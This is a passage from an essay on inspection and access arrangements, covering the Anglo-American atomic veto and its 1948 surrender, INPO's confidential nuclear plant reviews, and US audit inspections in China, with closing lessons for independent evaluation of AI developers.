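Britain made one decision under its veto over use, and it consented. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) records that, at the same 4 July meeting, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced the British government's agreement to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee took note. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, when they met in Berlin.

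Britain's consent was recorded 12 days before the first test of the bomb. It covered use against Japan in general and mentioned no city, date or number of bombs, so the United States did not have to ask again before bombing Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The published extracts record no British conditions.

Refusing would have been very difficult for Britain, which was also at war with Japan and depended on the United States for what it hoped to learn about the bomb. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether the Americans would have obeyed a British refusal, but we can see that the weaker partner's veto could work as a right to be asked. At the same meeting, Stimson explained what Truman might tell Stalin about the bomb. Britain had a formal say in that too, because the agreement required both governments to consent before either told a third party anything about it.

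### What the French could be told

The rule on third parties caused a much angrier dispute. Several French scientists had fled to Britain in 1940 and later worked in the Montreal laboratory. They had filed patents on nuclear reactors together with their former leader, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had stayed in Paris. Britain had secretly promised one of the scientists, Hans von Halban, that it would share nuclear information with France after the war in return for free use of the patents.

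American officials learned of this in 1944 and objected that it broke the Quebec Agreement. Halban then met Joliot-Curie. Groves wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*, that his agents questioned Halban afterwards in London. They concluded that he had gone far beyond the "barest outline" of the work and had disclosed information that Americans had developed and paid for.

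Joliot-Curie made nearly the opposite complaint. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Philippe Halban's Interview*, Halban's son recalls that Joliot-Curie thought his father had told the British and Americans too much and had failed to protect French interests. The son rejects that accusation. Neither the son nor Groves is a neutral witness, but Halban plainly could not meet his obligations to both groups, because each wanted secrets kept from the other.

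Britain broke its promise to France to satisfy the United States. Anderson and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wanted to offer the French a place in the project later, but Churchill refused. On paper, this veto was as mutual as the veto over use, but it had more force in American hands because the United States could stop sharing information if Britain ignored an objection, while Britain had little to threaten in return.

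### The end of access

Churchill had tried to secure postwar access. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt initialled a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, promising "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), titled after the British code name for the project, reproduces the note. The promise was much stronger than anything in the Quebec Agreement.

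However, hardly anyone in Washington knew about it. A few days later Bush was "much disturbed" to gather that Roosevelt had negotiated post-war terms without consulting his American advisers, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, where someone who did not recognise the code name had apparently misfiled it.

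In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The Combined Policy Committee then tried to turn it into a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper by Arneson, describes two obstacles. Britain had announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, and the Americans worried about helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack. The Americans also pointed out that the new United Nations Charter might require them to register any revised agreement. The old agreement's secrecy made it hard to amend, because registration could have made the terms public during talks on international control.

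The committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946. It was supposed to settle questions of interpretation, but its members repeated their governments' positions and referred the matter back to the governments. Attlee argued that "full and effective" had to include sharing what the Americans had learned about building plants. Truman quotes his reply in his memoirs (*Control of Atomic Weapons*), saying that nobody had told him the memorandum meant this and that he would not have signed it if they had.

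Attlee replied in June that Britain had left the large plants to the United States "in the confident belief" that it would be able to use what the Americans learned. He also noted that cooperation was continuing on raw materials, where it suited the Americans. Truman had the better argument about the Quebec Agreement, because the clause on plants covered only exchanges that would bring the wartime project to completion. Attlee would have had a stronger case under the Hyde Park note, though it was an informal promise by a president who had since died.

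Attlee had urged King to back Britain's reading, but King avoided offering any interpretation. The Canadian embassy wrote that Canada had always given the United States full information, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant (Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). Canada could thus show good faith without saying what it thought the Americans owed in return.

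Congress then settled the question with the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act strictly controlled atomic information and made no exception for allies. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. Britain had no court or arbitrator to turn to, and it could not easily appeal to American opinion because the agreements were secret. In 1947 British and Canadian officials were still asking for help with specific engineering problems. They thought these problems could delay some operations by six months or more without stopping the work, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian.

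Congress had passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. It learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). A Soviet agent had reported details of the agreement to Moscow within about two weeks of the signing. The secret had also begun to leak in London by autumn 1945, when Raymond Blackburn, a member of Parliament, alleged that a deal at Quebec had given the United States "a virtual monopoly" of industrial uses, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

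Congress might have made an exception for Britain if it had known about the agreement, but the exposure of a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, as a Soviet spy had already made sharing unpopular. Britain might also have lost its veto sooner if Congress had been told earlier, judging by how senators reacted when they did find out.

### The surrender of the veto

The congressional committee on atomic energy heard about the agreement in May 1947. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper objected strongly to letting another country forbid the United States to use the bomb. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting at which the senators discussed the veto in connection with Marshall Plan aid to Europe. They believed that Canada had a veto too, which the agreement's text does not support. Stimson had foreseen this trouble in 1943, when the consent clause was the only part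 of the agreement that bothered him.

American officials wanted to end the veto and obtain the British ore. In December 1947 Robert Lovett, the acting Secretary of State, cleared his negotiating plan with the congressional committee, including both senators (Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*). The American ambassador in London stressed to a British negotiator the "extreme importance" of keeping the subject out of congressional debate (Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). Britain needed American aid, so it had good reason to avoid a public row over a veto.

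The British delegation arrived with orders not to give up a single pound of uranium. It went home midway to consult and came back ready to agree. Under the settlement of 7 January 1948:

- The Quebec Agreement ended, and with it both the British veto and the president's power over British industry.
- The United States got all of the Congo's production for two years, along with 250 tons already on the way to Britain.
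- Britain agreed to run down its stockpile of about 3,200 tons to what its own programme needed.
- The three countries would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed.

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the congressional committee that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later confirmed much of what he said, though Lovett was speaking to an audience that wanted to hear of a victory. The United States consistently received most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain would have liked. Britain got a working arrangement in place of a stalemate, and freedom to develop nuclear power commercially. It had also given up a veto that the Americans might have ignored in a crisis, and giving up the ore was probably the greater sacrifice.

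The partners again avoided a treaty by writing the settlement into the minutes of a committee meeting and calling it a modus vivendi, an informal interim arrangement that needed no Senate vote. This time the administration showed it to the congressional committee. The British Parliament learned less. In 1949 a minister told it, accurately, that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949), and Britain did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954.

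### Truman's promise of 1950

Britain briefly seemed to recover part of its veto during the Korean War. At a press conference in November 1950, Truman gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. Attlee went to Washington, and on 7 December Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman declined, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

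*Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) documents the exchange and what followed. Truman's advisers had advised him not to make any commitment that restricted American action. The next day Lovett reminded him how much trouble the old consent clause had caused in Congress, and officials drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué as the official American position. They then asked the British to remove Truman's original promise from their minutes. The British took it out of the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

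Britain eventually regained access to American atomic secrets by building its own nuclear weapons, drawing heavily on what its scientists had learned during the war. Congress then amended the 1946 Act, and the two countries signed a new agreement in 1958.

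## Confidential reviews of nuclear plants and US audit inspections in China

Britain had no way to make the United States keep sharing atomic secrets. Two later systems have held up better, largely because refusing to cooperate is expensive. In one, American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants and keep the reports secret. In the other, American inspectors check accounting firms in China and publish much of what they find.

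### Inside a plant review

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident frightened the public and nearly bankrupted the plant's owner. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, and the operators govern it. In the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, INPO says its board has 12 chief executives and two presidents from its member companies.

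For most of its history INPO has reviewed each plant about every two years. A team of perhaps 20 people spends around two weeks there. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and operators on loan from other companies. They watch people work, sit in on control-room shifts, test crews on a simulator and interview staff. They compare the plant with the best practice they know of, which is a higher standard than the legal minimum that the NRC enforces. Visitors from other plants also take ideas home.

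The team discusses its observations with the plant's staff during the review so they can correct mistakes. At the end, a senior INPO official meets the company's chief executive, goes through the problems and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The company gets a written report and has to say how it will fix each problem. The next team checks whether the company fixed them.

The public sees neither the report nor the rating, but INPO holds a private meeting where it tells the other chief executives how each plant scored. An executive whose plant has a 4 must therefore face the people best able to judge what that means. The rating also affects insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own and which covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

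### Why operators press each other

Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) observes that one nuclear accident carries steep costs for the whole industry. Part of that cost comes from the Price-Anderson Act. If claims exceed the liability insurance of the damaged reactor's owner, the Act requires every reactor's owner to contribute, currently up to about $158 million per reactor.

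Suppose an accident causes $4.75 billion in claims beyond the first layer of insurance, and 95 reactors are in the scheme. Owners pay $50 million for each reactor they have, wherever the accident happened. If a careless company with two reactors caused the accident, it pays $100 million, or about 2% of the total, though it also loses its plant. The other owners pay the remaining 98%. Sharing the claims this way weakens the careless company's incentive to be careful, but gives the other owners a strong incentive to make it operate safely.

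Owners can lose even more when governments react to an accident at another company's plant. Germany shut eight reactors within days of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the way one owner's accident can hurt the others.

These companies also had less to lose by helping one another than companies in most industries do. When they founded INPO, American electricity companies mostly held regional monopolies, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from a plant in Georgia.

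### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this pressure came at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years and urged the company's managers to act, with little success. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

Management's recovery plans did not satisfy INPO. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave the company's board a scathing assessment. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and blamed the company's culture as well as the operators. The company's president and its chief executive both left within months. The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

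Peer pressure through INPO seems to have had much more force once the regulator had acted. INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run, while people living nearby did not know, and its private warnings worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. By then each month of delay was costing the company millions of dollars in replacement electricity. INPO did tell the board of directors that its managers were the problem, which regulators rarely attempt, and its admirers cite the case as proof that an industry body can bring down a chief executive.

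### The Critical Mass ruling

INPO also sends some of its papers to the NRC. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*, INPO gave the agency its safety reports voluntarily, on condition that it would not pass them on without INPO's consent. This condition gave INPO a veto over publication of the NRC's copies.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, tried to get such papers under the Freedom of Information Act. In an August 1982 letter to the group, the NRC (1982) identified two kinds that it held. Both described events and operating experience across the industry, and neither included the plant reviews. Some early reviews did become public. The agency's online library lists INPO's 1982 and 1983 evaluations of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants in a package that the NRC (2020) assembled in response to a records request.

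The argument over the event reports lasted until 21 August 1992, when the full federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). Under the older test, the government had to show that disclosure would do harm, for example by making it harder to get such information again. The court replaced that test for voluntary submissions. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the new rule lets the government withhold any commercial or financial information that a company volunteers and would not customarily release to the public.

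The argument for keeping the reports secret was that they drew on frank comments from plant employees, who might say less if a newspaper could print their words. The four dissenting judges, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to keep the older test, under which a court would check the claimed harm from disclosure instead of relying on whether the company customarily kept such information private. Critical Mass worried that agencies and companies would choose voluntary arrangements to keep records secret. The majority answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

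That answer matters for AI because developers also give CAISI access voluntarily. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use for compulsory submissions too, so a law requiring developers to hand over test records wouldn't automatically make those records public. Congress would have to specify separately what the government must publish.

### Whether the reviews made plants safer

American plants became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but usually less than once a year by the 2000s. Fewer emergency shutdowns mean fewer chances for something else to go wrong. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the NRC, INPO and a shift toward the issues that matter most for safety, and calls the result the highest level of safety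 and reliability in the world.

The improvement is real, but INPO's share of it is hard to measure. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and engineers got better at running a technology that was still fairly new. Owners had their own reason to want reliable plants, since reactors earn no revenue while shut down.

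Both INPO and the NRC missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, concluded from the events of 2010 that equipment problems and worker errors were still raising the risk of damage to reactor cores, and that owners had often recognised a problem but misdiagnosed it or left it unresolved.

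In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations, which it could read, in place of its own inspections. But in some cases the NRC had not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. Because INPO's warnings were secret, the public lost a source of information about these problems, even though the operators had what they needed.

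The idea appealed to other industries. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, Pate and INPO's then president, James Ellis, explained nuclear self-regulation to the presidential commission on the spill, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, liked the model but wanted a body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

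The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough. The commission thought chief executives could collectively press their peers to do better. BP's record illustrates what happens without that pressure. British investigators criticised its safety management after three accidents at a Scottish refinery in 2000. BP promised to learn from them, but in 2005 an explosion at a BP site in Texas killed 15 workers. A panel that BP itself had set up blamed the company for repeating its earlier mistakes. The companies that drilled alongside BP had no regular way of finding out whether it had fixed these problems.

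### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

When a Chinese company sells shares in New York, investors rely on an accounting firm to check its books. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect such firms. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and review the working papers to see whether the accountants checked enough to justify their opinion. The law also covers foreign accounting firms, because a company could otherwise escape scrutiny by hiring an auditor abroad.

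Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reports that mainland China and Hong Kong were the only two jurisdictions in the world to refuse US audit inspections, and that officials cited national security and confidentiality. The concern had some basis, since some of the audited companies were state-owned or worked in sensitive industries. But China could also use it to refuse inspection of companies with nothing sensitive to hide.

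More than a decade of negotiation failed to get US inspectors access. Refusal had few consequences for China, since its companies could still raise money in New York. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December.

PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* sets out how the law works. The board decides each year whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, must act against companies that use those firms. Under the original law, a company faced a trading ban after using such a firm for three years in a row. Congress aimed the penalty at companies with money at stake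 rather than at the officials refusing access, and the companies could lobby their own government.

Under this law, partial access counted as refusal, so China could not end the threat by showing inspectors the files of a few uncontroversial companies.

In December 2021 the board formally found that it couldn't inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* estimated that roughly 200 companies, together worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, would face trading bans if nothing changed. Five state-owned companies moved to leave American exchanges shortly before the two sides reached a deal, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). Their departure may have made the agreement easier for China to accept, because it put some of the most sensitive files beyond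 the reach of American inspectors.

### The agreement of August 2022

The board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The SEC's *Statement of Protocol* calls it the most detailed of the board's more than 20 arrangements with foreign authorities. The board's inspectors alone would choose which firms and audits to examine. They could see complete, unredacted audit papers and interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits.

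The SEC mentions a special procedure for a limited set of information, such as personal data, which inspectors could view but not take away. This is a sensible compromise because the inspectors still know what the information is.

China's regulator described the agreement differently, saying that American inspectors would get the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. An accountant might speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room, much as OpenAI's employees might when the company has approved the conversation. The agreement doesn't obviously solve this problem.

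PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) called the signing a first step and said the terms would give full access "if abided by". More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the terms. The PCAOB later said it had required sole discretion over selection, without consulting Chinese authorities, and the right to keep information as needed. The draft pact between OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had the opposite rule on keeping data. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB decided that China had met the board's conditions and withdrew its 2021 finding.

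Later that month, Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two, according to The Wealth Advisor. If access had stopped again, companies would have had one year less to find another auditor or another exchange.

### What the inspectors found

The first inspections covered eight audits, four at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four at PwC in Hong Kong. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four at KPMG and three of the four at PwC. The deficient audits included some of types of companies that China had previously put off limits. Such a deficiency means that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion, but the company's accounts may still be accurate.

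Seven out of eight is a very high rate compared with that year's figure for all firms, when inspectors found similar problems in about 40% of the audits they examined. But inspectors look for risky audits, and eight files are too few to estimate how often these firms get things wrong. Sun (2023), in *US Regulator Finds Deficiencies in Chinese Audits by KPMG and PwC*, adds that the results matched other first inspections around the world, so they were probably typical of auditors who had never been inspected before.

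The board published both reports in May 2023, but not in full. PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) has a notice on its cover that the law required parts to be omitted. Under one of the two provisions it cites, criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The public therefore learns about bad audits straight away, but hears about quality-control problems only if the firm fails to fix them in time. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems, but investors don't know about them for a year.

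The board also gained the power to impose penalties. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms a total of $7.9 million and sanctioned four individuals, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. The largest fines were for widespread cheating on internal training tests.

Companies still pay the accounting firms that check their books, just as companies in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors under the old system. The American inspections leave this conflict of interest in place but add a second check, with penalties for poor work.

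### The present state of access

Access continues, though neither side assumes it will last. In September 2025, George Botic, then the board's acting chair, reported in PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors* that the inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. He hoped they would improve audits over time, which suggests he did not yet have strong evidence of improvement in China. But he cited research by Phillip Lamoreaux linking the board's access to better audits in other countries, even those with good regulators of their own.

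Botic also described a shift to auditors outside China. About 70 mainland Chinese companies had sold shares in the United States for the first time that year, and most of them used such auditors. Some may have had good reasons, but Botic said the board would examine these cases closely. A strict inspection agreement with one country gives companies some reason to hire an auditor in another.

At least 13 Chinese companies have voluntarily given up their American listings, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*. The combined value of the Chinese companies still listed had fallen from $2.1 trillion to $1.09 trillion by March 2025. Much of that decline came from falling share prices and China's own crackdown on its technology companies, so it doesn't measure the cost of the audit law.

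In October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched an inspection in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes it as the first such visit by a head of the board. It reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation. Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement at the time, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

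### How the two systems compare

| Right | INPO's plant reviews | US audit inspections in China |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | INPO reviews every plant and assembles the team | The inspectors choose the firms and files |
| Redaction | The owner gets the full report, and the regulator can read it | None for inspectors, who can view but not remove a limited set of data; the law removes parts of the public version |
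| Publication | None; ratings go to fellow chief executives and affect insurance | A public report on each firm, with 12 months to fix quality controls before that criticism appears |
| Penalty for refusal | Pressure from peers, trouble with insurance and attention from the regulator | A trading ban on the firm's clients after two years |

Under both systems, the party under review cannot choose a friendly reviewer or keep a damaging finding from those who have power over that party. For INPO, they are other executives, an insurer and the NRC. For the PCAOB, they include investors, so the results need to be public.

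INPO's confidentiality is a smaller concession than it seems because the public has another source of information. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant, much like the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compared METR's staff, and publishes their findings.

### Which conditions hold among AI developers

AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are only a few of them, their engineers understand each other's systems, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. Developers may already know much about where their rivals are careless, since people move between the companies.

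AI developers share much less of the cost of each other's accidents, though. No law makes Google pay if an OpenAI model causes damage, and a rival's accident can be good for business. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two best models off the market in June, customers who needed a replacement could go to a competitor. Nuclear operators gained nothing comparable from Three Mile Island. Congress could create a common interest by requiring frontier developers to contribute to a compensation fund after a major accident, as plant owners do. It would have to decide how to divide the contributions, because plant owners pay per reactor and AI developers have no obvious equivalent.

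Competition is also a bigger obstacle for AI companies than it was for regional electricity monopolies. They might find it easier to adopt INPO's private rankings than its visits by engineers from rival companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* avoided comparing the four companies, but METR could have ranked their safeguards and sent the ranking only to their chief executives. A ranking of how well each company monitors its AI agents would reveal little about the company's next product, so it should be easier to defend under competition law than sharing capability scores.

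A confidential AI review would be hard to justify without a regulator like the NRC behind it. CAISI issues no licence that it could withdraw, and it doesn't station inspectors at the labs. If developers set up a confidential review body today, outsiders would learn less from it than they do from METR's redacted reports.

The PCAOB's main advantage was that it controlled something Chinese companies wanted. The European Commission has similar power over developers that want to sell in Europe. The White House accord has no such penalty, so a company that signed it and then gave its auditor only a week and access to a public API would lose only some goodwill.

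The audit inspectors also had established standards to check the files against. AI evaluators don't have such standards yet, as Cotra pointed out, so a legal right to see everything would not let them reach findings as clear as the finding that seven of eight audits were deficient.

Two features of the audit system would be easier to copy now. Developers and evaluators could define complete access before the work starts and agree that anything less counts as a refusal, which the evaluator would report publicly. This might have prevented part of the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI. Developers and evaluators could also adopt the rule that keeps criticism private while the firm fixes the problem. Twelve months would be far too long, since the developer would probably have replaced the model by then, but 60 days might be enough to repair a faulty monitor before its flaws are made public to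 attackers.
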